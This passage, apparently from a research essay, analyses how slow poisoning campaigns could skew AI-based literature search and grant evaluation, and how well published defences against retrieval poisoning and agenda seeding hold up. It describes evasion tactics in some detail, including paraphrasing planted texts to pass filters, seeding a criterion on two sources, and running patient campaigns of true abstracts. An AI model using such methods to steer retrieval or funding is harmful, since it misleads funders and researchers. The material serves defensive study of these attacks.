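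*When AI Meets Science* (2026) reports a similar pattern for 2004 to 2024. In most fields, the five most common topics made up a share of AI-based work about 20 percentage points higher than their share of other work. This study also compares papers that used AI with papers that didn't, so it doesn't show whether AI narrowed researchers' interests or whether researchers in a few suitable topics took up AI.

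*AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) compared research ideas generated by AI systems in a range of areas with human papers from the same areas. The AI ideas were 7.5% less spread out, and ideas from different models often overlapped. If such ideas entered an index in large numbers, they would add most to topics that already had many papers, though they might not attract funding.

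Science as a whole shows little sign of narrowing because of language models so far. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) found no change in the diversity of topics in physics and mathematics after 2022. Computer science narrowed at a nearly constant rate as the field converged on deep learning and generative AI. Diversity seemed to drop in health and life sciences, but much of the drop disappeared when 105 stock phrases were removed from the analysis, because the papers had converged more in format than in subject.

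None of these studies involved an attack, and none isolated automated evaluation as a cause. A poisoning campaign that moved one subfield by a few per cent would not show up in any of them.

### What pulls the other way

The obvious objection to the loop is that the index doesn't affect how materials behave. If material A degrades after 200 charges, more abstracts about A will not change that, and someone will eventually build a battery and find out. In the model, such results push a below 1, most strongly where tests are cheap and decisive. Weatherall and colleagues similarly found that large studies and large effects leave a propagandist with few misleading results to promote.

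The heart drugs show both the strength and the limits of this reply. A trial overturned the consensus, and many industry-funded researchers played leading parts in it. But it came ten years after Lown's warning, and for most of that time the field relied on a measure that made the drugs look good. Experiments correct a field only on the questions that someone funds, and if A disappointed, researchers might turn to a third material before anyone returned to B.

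Rival campaigns may also cancel each other out. The holder of a patent on B has as much reason to promote B as its competitor has to promote A, and two equal campaigns would leave the balance unchanged. Jinadu and colleagues cite a benchmark by Puerto and colleagues in which websites' gains from tailoring text to AI search became zero-sum as more of them did it. But equal campaigns need equal resources. The tobacco companies faced no industry that stood to profit from proving them wrong, and a line of research that began last year may have no backer.

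Human funders bring in information from outside the index, and they control most of the money. Suppose automated evaluators amplify a skew with a multiplier of 1.5, while human funders reduce it with a multiplier of 0.8. Near an even split, the overall multiplier is roughly the average of the two, weighted by how much money each group directs. The loop then amplifies the skew only if the evaluators direct more than about 29% of the money. These figures are invented, but they show why an evaluator that decides a few grants is much less worrying than one that screens every proposal before a human sees it. Human funders may also amplify the skew, since people favoured well-known papers long before language models did.

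A research line that loses support in one place can survive in another. Lown's group kept testing drugs by counting deaths while much of the field used the quicker measure. Funders in another country may use a different evaluator or none. An evaluator asked specifically about B will retrieve abstracts on B even if they make up 1% of the index, so anyone who looks for the literature on a neglected line can still find it.

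In Holman and Bruner's model, a method disappears when the last scientist who uses it leaves without having trained a successor. Slowing down agreement would help keep minority lines alive, and the philosopher Kevin Zollman found in earlier simulations that less connected communities often do better for this reason. Weatherall and colleagues, who like Holman and Bruner adapt Zollman's model, found a drawback. When the propagandist is winning, each extra year of debate provides more results to select from. A field may therefore have to choose between protecting its own diversity and protecting the outsiders who fund it.

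### The path nobody has traced

Nobody has traced the loop from end to end, which is the strongest reason for caution about it. In their September 2026 survey of AI in research and reviewing, Wang and colleagues looked for evidence that papers, reviews and citations from one round of science change later rounds through AI systems. They found support for most of the individual steps.

| Step | Evidence |
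|---|---|
| Doubtful or AI-written material enters the literature and stays | Researchers have observed it at scale |
| AI systems take in scholarly records | Developers document it. One public training collection, Dolma, contains tens of millions of papers |
| An added record changes a system's output | Controlled experiments show it, as with the single abstract that shifted drug rankings |
| The changed output alters a later paper, review or publication decision | Nobody has traced this from an identified record |

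Wang and colleagues looked for a complete path in which one known paper or review measurably changed a named AI system, and that change then altered a later scholarly outcome. They found none. Their search included innocent cases, such as a chatbot's error spreading by accident, so evidence is missing for accidental effects as well as for deliberate attacks.

This does not prove that the loop is harmless. To tell whether a campaign changed the outcome in the battery example, an investigator would need to know which ten abstracts the evaluator had read four years earlier, what score it would have given without the planted ones, and whether the funder would have acted differently on that score. A campaign could have changed the outcome even if nobody can now establish which abstracts the evaluator read.

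## Which defences work, and against what?

Most defences against retrieval poisoning act after a planted record has already entered the index. In their survey of secure RAG, Xu and colleagues found that 42 of the 64 attacks they reviewed start by altering the collection, but only 4 of the 56 defences start by protecting it. Only two of the defences cover attacks on queries that nobody can list in advance, and both mainly protect private data. An automated evaluator constantly faces such queries, because researchers have not yet written most of the proposals it will judge.

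No one has tested a defence against slow poisoning of a literature index, so the judgements below about slow campaigns are inferences from how each defence works.

### Keeping records out

arXiv's endorsement rule and one-year bans make false identities expensive. Since October 2025 the computer science section has accepted survey and position papers only after peer review. Such rules would hamper anyone uploading 25 papers a day, as someone did on Zenodo. They would hardly affect a patient attacker. Twenty identities that together post two abstracts a month need only one paper each every ten months.

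Reference-checking software can look up every cited title and reject a paper that cites works that do not exist. This would have stopped the bixonimania preprint, whose reference list included impossible papers. It would not stop a campaign built on true findings, because the cited papers would be real. A stricter check would compare each claim with the text of the paper cited for it. This should catch sources attached to the wrong claim, as in the CiteShade tests, but no reliable method exists yet.

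Comparing the references a publisher deposits at Crossref with those in the article itself should work best against a slow attacker. A sneaked reference appears in the deposit but not in the article, so the comparison can detect it whether the publisher adds one a year or a thousand at once. Crossref, or any index that copies its data, would have to repeat the comparison whenever a publisher revised a deposit, and would need access to articles behind paywalls. The comparison would not catch bought citations, because those appear in the citing article as well.

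An index can also hold new records back until someone has checked them. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Provisional Visibility*, propose a compromise for collections that take in text continuously. A new item is searchable at once, but a timer hides it unless a verifier approves it before a deadline. A late approval brings it back. The timer runs separately from the verifier, so a backlog of unchecked items cannot delay it. The time E for which an unchecked item stays visible is then limited to

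E ≤ T + δ

where T is the deadline and δ is the time the system needs to hide the item.

The team tried this on 600 newsgroup posts, with planted passages that repeated the target questions. When the verifier had a backlog, searches returned planted passages 34 times in the median run without a deadline and 7 times with a one-second deadline. Hiding everything until approval reduced this to zero, but kept honest posts out of the results for 6.3 seconds. In every backlogged run with the deadline, all six honest new posts timed out before the verifier reached them, and they typically disappeared for about five seconds.

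In a literature index, such delays would last weeks or months. If the battery index held back every abstract for three months, about six planted abstracts and 120 honest ones would be waiting at any time. Nearly all of the hundred planted abstracts would still be visible by the end of a four-year campaign, so the delay would help only if the verifier could recognise them.

The verifier in this study worked well only against the kind of attack it was prepared for. It caught 125 of 128 planted passages made by a known recipe, but only 4 of 64 that the team had disguised with ordinary text, and it rejected 65 of 320 honest posts. Suppose a verifier with those error rates screened the battery index, which receives 40 honest abstracts and two disguised ones a month. It would reject about eight honest abstracts a month and catch one planted abstract every eight months, or about 65 honest abstracts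 rejected for each planted one caught. Any planted abstract it approved would stay visible until someone found it by other means.

### Changing what the search returns

Hybrid search ranks records by keywords as well as by vectors, so a planted text has to do well on both. Thornton scored each record as

score = αv + (1 − α)b

where v is the vector similarity, b is the BM25 keyword score, and α sets the balance between them. Both scores are rescaled to run from 0 to 1 for each query, because raw BM25 scores have no upper limit and could swamp the vectors.

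Thornton built pairs of planted documents by swapping words until their vectors moved closer to a target question. In the computer-security collection, vector search returned both documents of a pair for 19 of 50 target questions, while hybrid search returned both for none of the 50 at any of the three values of α. Stuffing the same kind of document with keywords did not help the attacker, but 20 to 44% of pairs got through in a sample of 2,000 documents when they were designed from the start for both the vector and keyword scores.

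Hybrid search made no difference in the Wikipedia collection, where both documents in all 25 pairs reached the top results under every setting. The pairs failed only because they also appeared in results for harmless questions, and someone planting harmless-looking abstracts would have no reason to avoid that.

Hybrid search takes few resources and is worth using against machine-tuned text. It will probably do little against slow poisoning, because an abstract written by a competent battery researcher has both the right meaning and the right vocabulary.

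Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, place up to three filters between the retriever and the answering model:

- The clustering filter converts the retrieved documents into vectors with a different embedding model, sorts them into three clusters and keeps the largest.
- The overlap filter discards a document if its opening words largely repeat the question.
- The contradiction filter asks a language model to answer the question unaided, then drops documents that strongly contradict that answer without evidence of a legitimate update.

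With only the first two filters, PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 67% to 3% on Natural Questions, from 87% to 14% on HotpotQA and from 64% to 4% on MS-MARCO. The overlap filter caused most of this reduction. On Natural Questions, it cut the success rate to 4% by itself, because the planted texts began by repeating the question. When the attackers paraphrased the question instead, 32% of attacks succeeded against the same two filters. Adding the contradiction filter reduced this to 15% but added 16 to 19 seconds per question.

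Abstracts in a slow campaign don't need to repeat anyone's question, and true ones don't contradict anything. Even a false abstract could get past the contradiction filter if it imitated ToxicRAG, whose documents contain made-up updates of the kind the filter is supposed to accept.

The clustering filter could discard legitimate research. In the test with paraphrased questions, it removed about 17 of the 50 documents retrieved on Natural Questions. Only five of the 50 were planted, and about half of those got through the filter, so about 14 or 15 of the 17 removed were genuine. Many of these were probably irrelevant to a trivia question, but in a literature index the documents outside the largest cluster might be the papers on a minority approach. If a campaign made abstracts on material A the largest cluster among the ten, the filter would discard the abstracts on material B.

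### Putting passages to a vote

RobustRAG (Xiang et al., 2024) limits how much any one passage can influence an answer. The model answers the question separately from each passage, and a program combines the answers. A planted passage can therefore change the answer drawn from it, but not how the model reads the other passages.

Suppose an evaluator retrieves ten abstracts on the claim that material B is safe. Eight support the claim and two oppose it. Each planted abstract that replaces a supporting one lowers the supporting count by one and raises the opposing count by one.

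| Planted abstracts | B is safe | B is unsafe | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 2 | Safe |
| 1 | 7 | 3 | Safe |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | Safe |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | Tie |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | Unsafe |

With c planted abstracts, the honest majority wins only if 8 − c > 2 + c, so c must be less than 3. This assumes the attacker's best case, in which every planted abstract displaces one from the majority. Displacing one of the two abstracts that already oppose the majority would leave the count unchanged.

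The number of planted abstracts needed to change the result of a vote depends on how far the honest abstracts agree. If ten honest abstracts split evenly on whether A or B is more promising, a single planted abstract decides the vote. Voting therefore protects settled questions well but gives almost no protection to comparisons between competing research lines.

The method also assumes that few of the retrieved passages are corrupt, which becomes less likely the longer a poisoning campaign runs. If honest authors publish two papers a month on a narrow claim and an attacker plants one, a third of the papers published since the campaign began are planted. If the retriever drew its ten papers at random from that new literature, more than three would be planted on average, which is enough for a tie in the table. A quick attacker could reach the same share, but only with a burst of papers that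 someone might notice.

A true record also does not count as corrupt. If the patent holder chooses twenty accurate summaries, they all count as legitimate votes, and if three records repeat one laboratory's result, that result counts three times. A proof that two corrupted passages cannot change the answer would still be correct, but it would not cover either case.

Reading each record separately does help when an attack splits an inference across records. A model that never sees the two abstracts about gas together is unlikely to conclude that B fails early. But separate reading also hinders legitimate reasoning across papers. *RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that, with no attack present, RobustRAG lowered accuracy by 16 to 21 percentage points on HotpotQA, where most questions require facts from two documents. RobustRAG also takes a lot of compute, needing 31 to 36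 model calls per question when Munir and colleagues ran it.

RobustRAG can guarantee that some answers stay correct when a limited number of passages are corrupted. Xu and colleagues report this guarantee for 69 to 71% of questions in a multiple-choice test and for 31 to 38% when the model had to write its own answer. An evaluator's verdict on a proposal is more like a written answer than a multiple-choice one.

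#### Voting by geometry

Quan and colleagues' RAGSentinel compares vectors instead of counting answers. A small language model, separate from the one that answers, processes the question alone and then with each passage. RAGSentinel records the shift that each passage causes in the small model's internal state. It subtracts the average shift, which mostly reflects the topic, and finds the geometric median of what remains. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the others, and a minority of extreme values cannot move it far. RAGSentinel then drops passages that lie far from the median or from their neighbours, and passes on no more than half of the original list.

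With one planted passage among ten, the defence limited attacks to a success rate of at most 11% across three collections, three answering models and three kinds of attack, compared with 24 to 65% without a defence. When there was no attack, the defence lowered accuracy by 0 to 15 points. With two planted passages, attacks still succeeded in under 14% of cases, but with four or more, the attacker's answer became more common than the correct one.

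Quan and colleagues prove that their method removes every planted passage if honest passages outnumber planted ones and point in roughly the same direction, and if every planted passage lies well away from every honest one. The last two conditions fail when two lines of research, A and B, compete. Honest abstracts on A and B point in different directions, and a planted abstract that is true and favours A lies close to honest abstracts that favour A. If most of the ten abstracts favoured A, the method might remove the honest ones that favour B.

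### Asking where a record comes from

Provenance checks look at a record's history as well as its content. The best result so far comes from Gyevnár and colleagues, who repeated their experiment on altered datasets with two changes to the agents' instructions. One was a persona, a description of a rigorous and sceptical scientist. The other combined this persona with an audit, in which the agent asks five things about each dataset:

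- Does at least one credible publication use it?
- How many downloads, stars or citations does it have?
- Do simple statistics, such as the range and the mean, look abnormal?
- Does it agree with other datasets on the subject?
- Might someone have manipulated it?

The table gives the results of 150 runs for each set of instructions.

| Instructions | Agent used the altered data | False results got through, with or without a caveat | Agent flagged a problem |
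|---|---|---|---|
| Short research prompt | 86.0% | 77.3% | 8.0% |
| With persona | 80.7% | 55.3% | 30.7% |
| With persona and audit | 40.0% | 8.7% | 77.3% |

The audit reduced the rate of fully successful attacks, in which false results get through without any warning, to zero, compared with 16.67% for the persona alone. Agents with the audit still used the altered data in 40% of runs, but in most of these they recognised the manipulation or kept the false figures out of their findings. In three cases the audit advised against a genuine dataset because of real oddities in its numbers, a false-alarm rate of 2%.

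The three agents caught different cases, so detection under the audit rose by a further 18.67 percentage points when the team counted a dataset as flagged if any one agent flagged it.

The test suited the audit well because the team had falsified the data, posted it recently and given it no supporting publications. The agents' risk ratings depended most on disagreement with other datasets, followed by statistical anomalies. A true abstract about material A would show neither. Over four years, a campaign could also supply the citations and related papers that the audit checks for. Gyevnár and colleagues did not test an attacker who knew about the audit. They expect signals such as citations and downloads to become less reliable as AI systems produce more of them.

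#### Tracing a criterion to its first source

Provenance can also help against agenda seeding, an attack that introduces a new criterion on which the attacker's favourite leads. Luo and colleagues tried four defences against it. The figures below come from two of their three models, with 160 attacked runs and 160 clean runs.

| Defence | Attacker's product picked under attack | Best product picked without an attack |
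|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0% | 100% |
| Detecting instructions hidden in pages | 20.0% | 100% |
| Dropping searches that stray from the question | 20.0% | 100% |
| Telling the agent to cross-check its sources | 8.8% | 86.2% |
| Provenance tagging | 15.0% | 100% |

Instruction detection had no effect because the pages contained no instructions, but it raised the cost of each run by about 69%. Filtering out off-topic searches cut the share of runs in which the agent looked up the invented measure from 76% to 54%, but did not change the recommendations. The measure was so close to the subject that a threshold strict enough to block those searches would also have blocked many legitimate ones.

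Telling the agent to cross-check worked best against the attack, mostly because the agent became less likely to choose any product. Without an attack, it named no top product in 12.5% of runs. Under attack, it picked the best product less often than an undefended agent did. A funder would get a similar result from an evaluator that answered "insufficient evidence" whenever a proposal was unusual.

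Provenance tagging is more selective. If the agent's next search depends on a named concept that only one website has mentioned, the program marks the search as prompted by a single source. It also labels the pages found through that search, and a criterion that rests only on labelled pages cannot decide the outcome. The tags prevented eight of 32 wrong picks and did no harm when there was no attack.

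The attackers then planted the idea on two websites, and the defence nearly stopped working. Their product came first in 17.5% of runs with tagging and 18.8% without. A slow campaign could easily get two sources to mention a criterion, and in scholarship the second could be an honest author who had read the first. Luo and colleagues suggest looking for stronger signs of independence, such as links between publishers and the date an idea first appeared. Literature indexes already record some of this information, including co-authors, affiliations, references and dates.

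### Looking for drift

If a monitor compares this month with last year, a slow campaign will gradually become part of its baseline. A dated snapshot of the index avoids this because it does not change. The operator of an evaluator could keep one snapshot, write a fixed set of test proposals, and score them every few months against both the snapshot and the live index. The language model and the prompts must stay the same, so a model whose weights the operator can store is safer than one that a company may update or withdraw. Any lasting difference between the two sets of scores then comes from the records.

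Such a test could be quite sensitive. If the change in a proposal's score varies by one point (one standard deviation) from proposal to proposal, the number of test proposals needed to detect an average fall of δ points is

n = 6.18 / δ²

with the same 5% rate of false alarms and 80% power as before. Detecting a fall of 0.31 points, the size GPT 5.1 showed when it read gloomy summaries, would take about 64 proposals on material B. An operator could write those in weeks. Comparing the results of funded projects would take hundreds of projects and many years.

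The test can detect a shift in scores but not whether the shift is deserved. Scores for B should fall if honest researchers have found a flaw in it. The operator could remove the new records in groups, see which group accounts for the fall, and investigate its authors and funders. The test proposals would have to stay secret, since an attacker who knew them could avoid those topics. The operator would also need new proposals as the field changed.

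Comparing several indexes catches tampering with one of them. If someone altered the ranking rule at one search supplier, the same query would return different papers elsewhere. Luo and colleagues recommend a similar check, in which agents fetch content by more than one path. But comparing indexes won't detect tampering in a preprint that they all copied from the same server.

### Tracing and removing records

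Once a verdict looks wrong, the operator needs to find the records behind it. RAGForensics does this by asking a language model which retrieved passages led to a given false answer, so someone must first suspect the answer. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes TRACE, which does not require anyone to suspect an answer first. For each passage, TRACE calculates which words most strongly push the model towards an answer. If the same influential words recur across several passages, it checks them again and raises an alarm.

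In tests with five planted texts per question and five retrieved passages, TRACE, at a balanced setting, caught about 88% of attacks and raised false alarms on 13% of honest sets. The false alarms matter more for science, because TRACE can flag a well-replicated finding as a coordinated attack. Chen and colleagues assembled 17 sets in which at least three honest passages directly supported the correct answer, and TRACE raised an alarm in 39% of the tests on them. The patent holder's summaries, each reporting a different true result, might share less of the wording that TRACE looks for.

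How much to remove depends on how precisely the operator can identify the planted records. Bounded Provisional Visibility tested revoking a whole source, one batch of uploads or single items, and each removed all of the planted items. The collateral removal of clean items was about 83% by source, 43% by batch and zero by item. The paper also recommends keeping a permanent mark for each removed item, so that restoring a backup does not bring it back. An operator of a citation database would also have to remove the planted records' citations, which Google Scholar failed to do for deleted articles.

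#### Retracted papers

Retraction is the established way to withdraw a paper, but literature tools do not always pass on the warning. *Retractions, AI, and the Risks of Biomedical Misinformation*, by librarians at the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center, describes how three AI tools handled a breast-cancer paper that its journal retracted on 12 May 2025. PubMed and the publisher's website both displayed prominent warnings.

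| Tool | What a user saw |
|---|---|
| SciSpace | No warning, and an old copy of the PDF without a retraction mark. Its chatbot replied that the paper did not discuss whether it had been retracted |
| Consensus | No warning in the tool, but a link to the publisher's page, which had one |
| Elicit | No warning in the summary, but "RETRACTED" throughout the full text and on every page of the PDF |

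This test covered one paper, and the companies may have improved their tools since, but it still suggests a simple fix. MSK Library recommends that AI tools check several sources of retraction notices, including the Retraction Watch Database, and flag retracted papers automatically. An automated evaluator should do the same before it reads an abstract, because a program that reads only titles and abstracts would miss a warning printed inside the PDF.

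Retraction can undo a hoax such as bixonimania, but it offers no remedy for a campaign of true records.

### Who would the defences keep out?

Many of these defences treat unusual records as suspicious, so they put new or unorthodox research at a disadvantage. arXiv's endorsement rule, which stops invented authors at invented universities, also burdens real authors at universities where nobody knows an endorser. Two of the five audit questions are about whether others already cite or download a dataset, so a newcomer's first dataset will score badly. Provenance tagging discounts any criterion that only one source has proposed, including honest criteria when they are new.

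The contradiction filter has a related problem because it compares papers with what the model learned in training. Munir and colleagues tested the mildest case, using ten questions about events after the model's training ended. The model abstained and removed none of the 50 honest documents. The filter is more likely to remove a finding that overturns something the model learned in training.

These errors would disadvantage less established research lines. An established line has more citations, more endorsers and more papers to form a majority cluster, so its records pass more easily. If A is already ahead, a defence that favours prominent work will widen A's lead in what the evaluator reads. In the model of the feedback loop, this raises the multiplier a, so an evaluator protected this way could amplify a skew that nobody planted. Such a defence might even help the patent holder after a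 few years of successful publishing.

Some measures carry less of this risk because they do not judge whether a record is unusual. Checking deposited references against the article, or checking for retractions, treats a famous laboratory and an unknown one alike. Labelling a record is also less drastic than excluding it. An index could show who funded a paper and when a claim first appeared, and let the evaluator or a human reader decide what to make of it. But funding labels depend on honest disclosure, and a covert campaign would not disclose its funding.

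An evaluator could also count research groups instead of papers when it weighs support for a finding. One laboratory's result would then count once, however often other records repeated it. A newcomer with a single paper would lose nothing. But a poisoning campaign that used twenty apparently unconnected names would still count as twenty groups, and a laboratory that had run ten separate experiments would get credit for only one.
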